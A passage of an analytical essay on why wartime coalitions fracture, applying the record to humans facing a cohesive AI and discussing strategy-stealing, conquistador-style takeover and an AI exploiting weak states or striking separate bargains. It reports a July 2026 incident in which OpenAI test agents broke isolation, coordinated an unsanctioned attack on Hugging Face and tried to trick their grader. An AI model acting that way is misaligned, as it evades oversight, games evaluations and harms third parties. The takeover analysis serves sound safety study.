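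The better explanation is that an enemy can treat partners differently when they fight in different places. It can stop attacking one of them, give back a province or threaten a new offensive without affecting the other. On a shared front, a truce with one partner is hard to carry out because its troops stand next to units that are still fighting. The other partner is also more likely to notice preparations for the truce and better able to stop them.

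An ally that fights on a separate front may still refuse an enemy's offer to abandon its partner. In May 1866 Austria offered Italy the province of Venetia if it stayed out of the coming war with Prussia. Italy wanted Venetia and would be fighting on its own front, far from the Prussians, but it refused. Prussia then won quickly and stopped fighting in July without Italy's agreement.

Distrust may also partly explain why partners fight on separate fronts. Hungary and Romania could not fight side by side on the Don because each feared the other, and such partners would be more likely to desert each other wherever they fought. If distrustful partners tend to choose separate fronts, then separate fronts will seem to cause departures that distrust would have caused anyway.

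Romania's exit fits the finding about losses better than the one about fronts. Its armies were still fighting beside German ones when a Soviet offensive broke through them on 20 August 1944. Three days later King Michael had Antonescu arrested and ended the war against the Allies, and by 25 August Romania was at war with Germany. The armistice of 12 September required Romania to pay $300 million in reparations, give up land in the east and supply at least 12 divisions against its former partners. It also gave Romania a reason to fight Hungary, from which it could expect to recover all or most of Transylvania.

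Hungary tried to leave that October. Its ruler, Miklós Horthy, announced an armistice, but German troops already in Budapest forced him out and kept Hungary in the war. A strong partner nearby can evidently stop a weak one from leaving, though a coalition is unlikely to get much willing effort from a partner it keeps by force.

A coalition member may end a war while it is winning, as France did in 1859. In *Speaking with one voice*, Min (2022) analysed two centuries of wars between states and linked wartime diplomacy to success as well as failure. He found that a coalition member's readiness to negotiate depends on battlefield results and on how evenly the members share the military burden.

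His measure of the balance runs from 1/n, when all n members contribute equally, to 1, when one member contributes everything. The median coalition scores 0.66, so heavy dependence on one member is normal. The Allies in the Crimean War were more evenly matched. After they captured Sevastopol in 1855, France wanted peace while Britain wanted to fight on. Britain gave way because it could not easily continue without the French army.

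### Elections, new leaders and the Iraq coalition

Spain withdrew its troops from Iraq in 2004 after the Socialist leader José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, who had promised to bring them home, won the election. Fronts and losses explain little about this decision. Research on such cases has looked at domestic politics instead, with conflicting results.

Mello (2019), in *Paths towards coalition defection*, summarizes earlier work on withdrawal. Pilster, Böhmelt and Tago studied coalition operations from 1946 to 2001 and found that withdrawal becomes more likely when a country's leader changes or when a democracy holds an election during the operation. In his own study of Iraq, Tago found that upcoming elections sped up departures but that changes of leader were unrelated to their timing. Other studies, including Ajin Choi's 2012 article *Fighting to the Finish*, find that democracies keep their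 wartime commitments even when their leaders change.

These findings can be reconciled. Choi asks whether democracies are more reliable than other states, while Tago compared members of one coalition, most of them democracies. Democracies could be more reliable on average and still be most likely to leave around elections. A coalition fighting for survival also differs from one whose members have sent a few hundred troops to please an ally, since a new prime minister can withdraw those troops with few consequences.

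The political scientists Nieman and Gibler argue that democracies appear to be better allies only because they tend to be in peaceful regions, where nobody tests their promises. Their argument applies to alliances, not to states already at war, so it is a stronger objection to claims about which states join their allies' wars than to claims about which states stay in them.

Mello examined 51 leaders from 29 democracies in the Iraq coalition between March 2003 and the end of 2008. Eighteen of them (35%) announced a unilateral withdrawal. The share of countries could be as high as 62%, because a country could have several leaders in that period but withdraw only once. Both figures are well above Weisiger's 20%, although Iraq after the invasion was mostly an occupation facing an insurgency, not a war between states.

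His method, fuzzy-set Qualitative Comparative Analysis, looks for combinations of conditions that regularly occur with an outcome, rather than estimating the average effect of a single factor. It grades each case from 0 to 1 on each condition, such as how far to the left a government is. A change of leader led to early withdrawal only when the new leader was on the left and no election was near. Zapatero fits this pattern, as does Kevin Rudd, who withdrew Australia's combat troops after Labor won the 2007 election. In many other cases, the leader who had sent the troops also withdrew them, with no election near. Casualties and the size of a country's commitment mattered more than earlier studies had suggested.

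Tago may have found no effect for leadership change because the effect depends on whether the new leader is on the left or the right. If new leaders on the left withdraw and those on the right stay, the average effect may be close to zero.

Mello's account of electoral motives is less convincing. He suggests that leaders withdrew long before an election to get an unpopular issue off the agenda. That is possible, but the leaders in Tago's study supposedly withdrew because an election was close. If both early and late withdrawals count as evidence of electoral motives, almost any withdrawal would.

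The departures from Iraq had little military effect. Weitsman, in *With a Little Help from Our Friends?*, reports that 16 countries had left and 23 remained. The remaining partners had fewer than 7,000 troops, compared with 146,000 Americans, so the force would have shrunk by less than 5% even if they had all left at once.

Weitsman thinks the political damage was greater. She argues that each departure reminded voters elsewhere that the war was unpopular and made the burden seem less fairly shared, and that Spain's exit produced a backlash in American and British opinion. Her argument applies even to Moldova, which had 12 soldiers in Iraq. But the war was going badly and Americans were dying, and that could have turned voters against it even if Spain had stayed. American troop numbers rose in 2007 while partners were leaving, and violence in Iraq then fell sharply.

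Payments did not keep Poland in the Iraq war permanently, just as payments in 1794 had not kept Prussia in the war against France. According to Weitsman, the United States paid about $240 million towards Poland's deployment in 2003, and Poland withdrew its last 900 troops in October 2008. The money may have delayed the withdrawal, since the Polish government kept troops in Iraq for five years despite voters' opposition to the war.

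### Allies who never arrive

A coalition can also fall short because a state expected to fight never does. In November 1805 Prussia promised to join the Third Coalition if Napoleon rejected its terms. Its envoy was still waiting to deliver them when Napoleon won at Austerlitz on 2 December. Two weeks later the envoy signed a treaty with France that gave Prussia the British king's German territory of Hanover. Austria and Russia had lost a prospective partner, but Prussia had not abandoned a coalition in Weisiger's sense because it had not yet fought in one.

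Researchers usually study this problem by checking whether states honour their alliance treaties when war breaks out. Their estimates differ enormously:

| Estimate | Period | Share honoured |
|---|---|---|
| Studies from the 1980s | From 1816 to as late as 1965 | About 25% |
| Leeds and colleagues (2000) | 1816–1945 | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) | 1816–2003 | 50% |
| Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) | About 200 years | About 67% |

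The lowest figure comes mostly from a mistake about what allies had promised. Leeds and colleagues explain in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* that many treaties apply only to particular enemies or regions, and many do not require a state to fight at all. An ally that promised neutrality and stayed neutral has kept its word. When the researchers compared behaviour with the actual promises, they found that allies had kept them about three times in four.

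Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the data to 2003 and found that 50% of alliance commitments were fulfilled in war. The Cato Institute (2023), apparently citing this study, gives rates of 66% before the Second World War and 22% afterwards. On those figures, adding the later period would explain about 16 of the 25 points between the two overall estimates, and differences in the data and coding for the earlier period would explain the other nine.

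The change is even sharper for defence pacts. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, counts 59 tests of defence pacts in these data before 1945 and 43 from 1945 on. It gives an overall success rate of 41.18%, or 42 of 102. It also gives a figure of 13.95%, which must refer to the later period because it matches 6 of 43. The pacts therefore succeeded in 36 of the 59 earlier tests, or 61%.

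Storm gives several reasons to doubt that governments became so much less trustworthy after 1945. Only 19% of the defence pacts in force after 1945 faced a test, compared with 53% before, and the pacts that deterred an attack never entered the data. Aggressors have good reason to attack states whose allies look unreliable, so the tested pacts were probably less reliable than the rest.

The scoring is also strict. To count as honouring a commitment, an ally must contribute at least 1,000 troops or suffer at least 100 battle deaths, and sending weapons or warships is not enough. By this standard the United States honoured none of its commitments after 1945. Storm finds only five real tests of American promises, and two of those come from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador. The United States had promised to defend both countries, so it could not have helped one without fighting the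 other. Another is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, which counts as a failure even though the American navy escorted Taiwanese supply convoys.

In the newest estimate, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (*What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, 2025) find that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances tested by war. They also find lower reliability after 1945, particularly for alliances with many members, but they attribute the low figure for those alliances to a small number of closely related cases, which are poor evidence that states in general have become less trustworthy.

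Even the more favourable estimates suggest that a government planning for war should worry more about allies that don't join than about partners that leave. If two-thirds of 30 allies joined and 20% of those later left, ten would be missing from the start and four would leave during the war. These figures are only illustrative, because the first rate is for treaties and the second is for states that fought.

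### Does withdrawal cause defeat?

The dates when states left the wars against France suggest that defeat usually comes before departure, which agrees with Weisiger's finding about recent losses. But a departure that follows one defeat can still cause the next. Russia left the Second Coalition after its defeat at Zurich, and Austria fought France without a Russian army the following year and lost at Marengo and Hohenlinden. Russian help might have changed the result, since Austria had lost to France without it in 1797 but had driven the French out of most of northern Italy alongside Russian troops in 1799.

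Losing a small partner can also weaken a coalition more than the partner's size suggests, because it can lead others to leave. Suppose three partners have strengths of 5, 4 and 3 against an enemy with a strength of 8, and a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength. Together the partners have a 60% chance of winning. If the weakest leaves, this falls to 53%. But if the partner with a strength of 4 will fight only when the chance is at least 55%, it leaves too, and the last partner's chance falls to 38%.

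Expectations about who will win can produce the opposite error. A government may leave a coalition because it expects defeat, just as Italy joined the side it expected to win in 1940. Departures will then be correlated with defeat even if the missing troops would have made no difference.

The most useful cases are therefore departures that had little to do with the fighting. One comes from the Seven Years' War, a generation before the French Revolution. By the end of 1761, Austria, Russia and their partners had brought Prussia close to collapse. The Russian empress Elizabeth died in January 1762, and her successor, Peter III, who admired the Prussian king, made peace and returned everything Russia had conquered. Austria made peace the following year without recovering the province of Silesia, its main aim. Austria was also running out of money, but Prussia would probably not have escaped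 so lightly if Elizabeth had lived.

Spain's departure from Iraq also followed a change of leader, but Spain had only about 1,300 soldiers there, and their withdrawal had little effect on the ground. Russia, by contrast, had supplied one of the two main armies fighting Prussia. The damage from a departure depends heavily on how much the member was contributing and whether the others can replace it. France lost Russia as a partner in 1917–1918 but gained the United States, and still won.

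Romania was much harder to replace in 1944. The Soviet breakthrough had already doomed many of the German troops there before Romania changed sides, but its exit made the defeat much worse because Germany lost the Romanian oilfields and its retreating troops suddenly had a hostile army behind them. By then Germany was losing on every front, and it would almost certainly have lost the war even if Romania had stayed.

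## What coalition costs suggest about humans facing a cohesive AI

A cohesive AI opponent would be a set of AI systems that pursue one aim against humans without having to bargain among themselves. Even Napoleon's side was less cohesive, because he depended on generals, conscripts and allies who could fail or desert him. No such AI opponent exists, and future AI systems may have to bargain as much as states do. But some arguments about the dangers of advanced AI depend on how well divided humans would do against such an opponent, and the record of coalitions is one of the few kinds of evidence on that question.

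### Copying the other side's strategy

Paul Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people want. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), he imagines a world in which humans control 99% of all resources and an unaligned AI, one with goals of its own, controls 1%. If the humans split into 99 equal groups, each group has as much as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, all 100 players have the same prospects, so humans should expect to end up with 99% of the influence. Christiano takes this symmetry argument from Jessica Taylor's work on coalitions in games where the players' payoffs always add up to 1.

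The argument depends on Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a comparable strategy that would gain them about as much influence. If the AI grows rich by investing well, for example, an aligned AI can make the same investments and put the money into its owners' account. Christiano adds that the influence must be flexible, because humans don't yet know what they will want to do with it.

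He thinks the assumption is close enough to true to be useful, though not strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important in his view is that humans may be unable to build aligned AI at all, which would leave them without the means to copy anything. The ninth is that AI systems may have goals that are easy to state precisely, so they could agree on an explicit compromise and work together very efficiently, while the humans fail to form 99 equally efficient groups.

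The argument assumes less than it seems to, because the 99 groups don't have to cooperate with each other. But the members of each group do have to act together, and a hundredth of the world's population is about 80 million people, roughly the population of Germany. States of that size can act together, though with plenty of internal disagreement.

Christiano expects coordination to be manageable. People who want influence could hold lotteries to concentrate it in fewer hands, divide what they gain jointly, or vote to overrule certain uses of influence. He notes that many of these methods work much better among people who have similar preferences or trust each other. That is a serious limitation if the parties are states, because a lottery works only if the losers accept the result, and governments have often broken much smaller promises to their allies.

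He also makes a simpler point, that a majority does not have to copy a minority because it can just stop it. Stopping the minority is a task for a coalition, and here the evidence from wars is more relevant. If division costs the humans part of their strength, they need more than half of all power to match a cohesive opponent. Someone who keeps a fraction k of their strength needs a share of 1 / (1 + k):

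| Strength lost to division | Share of all power needed to match the AI |
|---|---|
| 10% | 53% |
| 40% | 63% |
| 75% | 80% |
| 90% | 91% |

With 99% of the power, humans could waste nine-tenths of it and still be about ten times as strong as the AI. Waste alone would therefore decide the outcome only if the two sides were already fairly close in power. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, questioned this starting point in a comment on the essay. He agreed that humans with 99% of resources, aligned AI and no infighting would probably keep what they had, but he wondered how they would reach that position. In the scenarios that worry him most, people fail to solve alignment but deploy the systems anyway, and the unaligned AIs end up with most of the resources.

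The AI could also catch up by caring about fewer things. In Christiano's example, an AI with 1% of the resources devotes all of them to influencing the future, while humans devote only a tenth of theirs. The AI's 1% then competes with 9.9%, which gives it about 9% of the influence. The humans resemble a coalition member that keeps most of its army at home, but they are using the rest of their resources to live their lives, so their holding back doesn't show a failure to cooperate.

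### Small forces that found large allies

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, objects to the idea that anyone who wants to take over the world must first be stronger than the rest of it combined. He considers this model of military takeovers simplistic and thinks the European conquests of the early sixteenth century contradict it. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and controlled the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro did much the same to the Inca empire with even fewer men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, although his opponents' technology was not far behind his own.

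Kokotajlo attributes the conquerors' success to better technology and to diplomatic and strategic skill gained from earlier conquests. Even without science-fiction weapons, an AI with moderate advantages of this kind might be able to advise one human faction, help it defeat the others, and become the real ruler in the process.

The usual objection is that the invaders of the Americas won mainly because smallpox and other infections from Europe devastated the population. Kokotajlo answers that disease can't explain the Portuguese successes in Asia, and that even a 90% loss of strength would have left the American empires far stronger on paper than the invaders. But an empire that has lost its ruler, many of its officials and a large part of its army may be unable to use what remains, so its loss of strength could be much greater than its loss of people. It is also hard to judge from three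 famous successes how often such gambles fail.

The conquest of Mexico is an odd example of a small force beating a large one, because native allies, above all the Tlaxcalans, made up nearly all of the army that took the capital. In modern terms, a coalition defeated an empire. Cortés contributed a plan and some valuable troops, and his allies joined him because of old hatreds among the peoples of the region.

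That makes the case more useful for thinking about human division, since a partner that changes sides shifts the balance of power twice as much as one that leaves. Suppose humans hold 70% of all power and an AI holds 30%. If partners with 21% drop out, the others still have 49% against the AI's 30%. If those partners join the AI, the others have 49% against 51%. A government that would never knowingly help an AI defeat humanity might still accept an AI's help against a rival, especially if the government believed it controlled the AI.

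The conquerors were also badly divided. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war over Peru. So although cohesion among AI systems would make things worse for humans, the AIs might win without it if humans were even more divided, or if the AIs quarreled only after the important victories.

### Would AI systems act as one?

The engineer Eric Drexler has long argued against assuming that AI systems would act together. In his view, developers can build very capable AI as a range of separate services, each designed for limited tasks, instead of a single agent with long-term aims. Different systems can also check one another. Collusion is harder to sustain when the systems have different training and information, when they cannot communicate freely, and when some are assigned to find fault with the others.

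Copies of one model are the obvious exception, because they have the same training and tend to reason in the same way. But even they could have conflicting aims. If each copy's goal is to complete its own task or keep itself running, having the same goal can make them rivals, just as two kings who both want Milan are rivals.

Some evidence comes from a July 2026 incident during an OpenAI cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined an unsanctioned attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

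Most of the participating agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and wanted to trick the automated system that graded them. A general way of doing this would help all of them. Human allies have a reason to free ride when they can fully share the benefits of a goal, but some of the agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gain information for what they called the "collective".

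Few coalitions could match this apparent willingness to sacrifice, but the agents may have given up little. METR explains that some of these agents believed the grader would disqualify them anyway because of what they had already seen.

The figure of 700 out of 1,200 is also a poor measure of loyalty. By the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of the agents then using the message board had joined the attack, so many of the other 500 may have stopped running before it began. The tens of thousands of agents who never used the board cannot be counted as dissenters either, because many probably never found it.

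Coordination took the agents some effort. One of them acted as an organiser, gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and complained that too many agents were duplicating each other's work. The agents also developed conventions for claiming tasks, stopping work and vetoing plans. In three days they had built something like a headquarters. Britain and France took more than three years to do the same, though the agents had no voters, national armies or capital cities to defend.

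Their cohesion also had a drawback. Within hours they had found a way to produce the answers the test required, but they believed the grader would check how they got them. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to get past a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up. A more divided group might have included an agent that tried submitting the answers. Cohesive opponents can all make the same mistake, as the Allies did when they united behind Nivelle in 1917.

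Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in his summary of the same investigation, reports that one internal OpenAI model was the main participant and that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Cooperation therefore did not require identical copies, although both models came from the same company and had similar tasks. The incident is good evidence that copies of a model can organise themselves quickly when their interests coincide, but weak evidence about rival companies' models or systems whose aims conflict. It also counts against relying too much on Drexler's remedies, since these agents were supposed to be isolated too.

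### Dominant members and pre-war promises

Battlefield coalitions have depended on one strong member. Those without American forces won no more often than armies fighting alone. If a fairly cohesive AI opponent did appear and this pattern held, which states joined a human coalition would matter more than how many did, and the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, would be the most valuable members.

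This seems likely to carry over in part. A coalition without one of the two would have no say over many of the most powerful computers, which an AI might need to grow. But American strength in past wars came from soldiers, ships, aircraft and factories that the enemy could not easily reach, let alone take over. A country that runs its armed forces and industry with AI might be the strongest member of the coalition until those systems stopped obeying it. The United States also entered both world wars late but still had time to make a difference, which a much faster war might not allow.

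Coalitions whose members had signed defence treaties before the war also did well, though perhaps mainly because they included no rebels or militias. The United States and China have no such treaty with each other, but Xinhua reported in September that they had agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents (*Urgent*, 2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

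Two months later, the channel was still short of details. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who will staff each end of the line. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship allows.

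Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm meeting that left their disputes over advanced chips and export controls unresolved. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN, says the next round of the US-China AI dialogue was set for the 27th. The Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had led the dialogue in September.

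None of this amounts to an alliance against an AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that even an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". By Morey's standard, two states that only exchange information are not yet a coalition, because they have no joint plan. If an AI attacked both tomorrow, they would probably fight it separately.

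Still, the channel could solve a problem that past coalitions rarely had. Britain and France knew in 1914 that Germany was attacking them. If AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure from American computers, Beijing might reasonably suspect Washington. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, whom The Straits Times also quotes, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately. An opponent that could make its attacks look like a rival state's might prevent a coalition from forming.

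### Practice and command

Coalitions whose members had fought together before won much more often than other coalitions. Experience against any enemy counts, so human armies can meet this condition even though none has fought an AI. A coalition that included the United States and Britain would meet it because the two countries invaded Iraq together in 2003. The American and Chinese armies last met in a major war in Korea, where they fought on opposite sides.

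Experience of working together would probably help partners against an AI for the same reasons it helped in past wars. They learn whom to call, which promises to believe and how each other's equipment works. Allied officers learned some of this from tank battles in Iraq, but very little about what to do when they can't trust their own computer networks. Governments could learn more by practising responses to a runaway AI together, and they would also learn something from small real incidents. But much of the benefit in past wars came from surviving the first battles. Britain and France had weeks to improve between Mons and Ypres. A fast AI might win in the first battle, before the partners could use what they learned from it.

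AI systems could also gain experience working together. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, two months before the attack.

The lesson about unified command is harder to apply to humans facing an AI. In Morey's data, coalitions with a single commander did best, and slow consultation would do even more harm against a fast opponent. But the Allies of the First World War accepted Foch only after nearly four years and a near-disaster, and Morey's comparison is biased toward unified commands because a coalition had to last long enough to create one. A single commander would also be an attractive target. An AI that could forge the commander's orders or feed him false reports might do more harm than it could by deceiving ten commanders who check with each other.

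An agreed rule, like the Trachenberg plan of 1813, may suit governments better than a commander. Governments could agree in advance on what evidence would oblige them all to disconnect certain data centres. They would still have to trust each other to do it, since the first country to switch off its systems would be at a disadvantage if the others hesitated.

Minval Politika's *Трамп и Си обсудили ограничения на применение искусственного интеллекта в военных целях* cites a television interview in which Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI must not carry out major military operations autonomously. The agreement is not about fighting an AI together, but if both countries kept to it, an AI would have fewer weapons to seize. Their decisions would also be slower, which could hurt them against an opponent that had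 no such rule.

### Weak members and separate bargains

The lesson of Stalingrad, that an attacker will look for the weakest sector, seems to carry over best, and in a harsher form. An AI that could copy itself might need only one country with poorly protected computers to survive everyone else's attempts to shut it down. Suppose each of 20 countries has a 95% chance of keeping it out, and their chances are independent. The chance that all 20 succeed is

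0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

At 99% each, it rises to 82%. In practice the failures would probably be related, because many countries use the same software and a single flaw in it could let the AI into most of them at once.

Excluding a weak state from a coalition against an AI would leave that state's computers connected to the internet, so stronger members would have a good reason to pay for its defences. But a foothold in a small country would not be enough for the AI to win. It would still need electricity, hardware and some way of affecting the rest of the world, just as the Soviets needed hundreds of tanks to exploit the gap in the Romanian line.

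Weisiger found that coalition members were more likely to abandon their partners if they fought on separate fronts or had recently suffered losses. Both conditions could easily arise in a conflict with an AI. Attacks on power grids, banks or armies might hit each country separately, and a government could make a private bargain with no neighbour's troops nearby to notice. The AI could offer one state relief from attack, new technology or help against an old enemy, much as Napoleon won over Russia at Tilsit.

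A bargain also has to be believable. Russia could expect Napoleon to keep his side for a while because he wanted Russian help against British trade. An AI that still needed people to run its power stations would have a similar reason to treat them well. Once it could manage without them, nothing would make it keep its word, and a government that understood this should refuse the bargain. Yet governments have accepted dangerous terms when the alternative was immediate defeat, and an AI that could predict which government was closest to giving in could approach that one first.

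An AI might also threaten everyone at once. Christiano describes a world in which 99% of agents have one set of values and 1% have another. The minority might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets an even split, and the majority can't copy the threat because it wants the world to survive. He could imagine this being a serious problem. It would be worse for a coalition, since members would have to agree on how much risk to take, and those who feared the threat most would press the others to give in.

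Humans could use wedge strategies too, if the AI side were less united than it seemed. They might offer some systems continued operation in return for information about the others. Drexler's argument matters most in practice here, because an opponent made up of different systems with different aims would have members worth tempting away. If the AI side were truly cohesive, only it could use the tactic.

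### Why the numbers do not transfer

The studies compare coalitions with lone states, which are not cohesive either. Nivelle won approval for his offensive in 1917 by threatening to resign, and American agencies worked at cross purposes in Afghanistan. Suppose such quarrels mean that a state uses only 80% of its potential strength, and a coalition fights 90% as well as a state with the same resources. The coalition would then use only 72% of its potential, while a perfectly united opponent would use all of it. War data can help to estimate the 90% but not the 80%. So although coalitions without the Americans fought about as well as other armies, soldier for soldier, their divisions could still put them at a disadvantage against a cohesive AI.

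Coalitions have often won by outlasting their enemy. Napoleon could not replace the horses he lost in Russia, and Germany ran short of men in 1918. No dataset includes an enemy that can copy itself. An AI could replace a destroyed copy in moments if it had a computer to run it on, so destroying copies would achieve little. But it would also need chips and electricity, which are much harder to hide or replace than copies. A long war could therefore favour humans as long as they controlled the chip factories and power plants.

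Coalitions have also never fought an enemy that thinks and acts much faster than they do. The July agents went from their first message to a joint attack in about three days. Prussia and Austria could lose a battle, argue for months and try again in a new coalition a few years later, and this ability to recover explains much of the coalitions' final success against France. If an AI could win in weeks, the coalitions' five early defeats would be a better guide to how humans would fare than their two later victories.

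Shared danger might make people cooperate better than these cases suggest, since no government could gain from an AI that would eventually destroy it too. Fear of defeat did persuade Haig to ask for a supreme commander in March 1918. But the Germans were already threatening Paris in 1914, when Sir John French and Joffre argued over who could give orders to whom. The armies may have cooperated in 1918 because both could see that the separate retreats they were considering would lose the war. Governments facing an AI would need to reach the same conclusion while they could still retreat.
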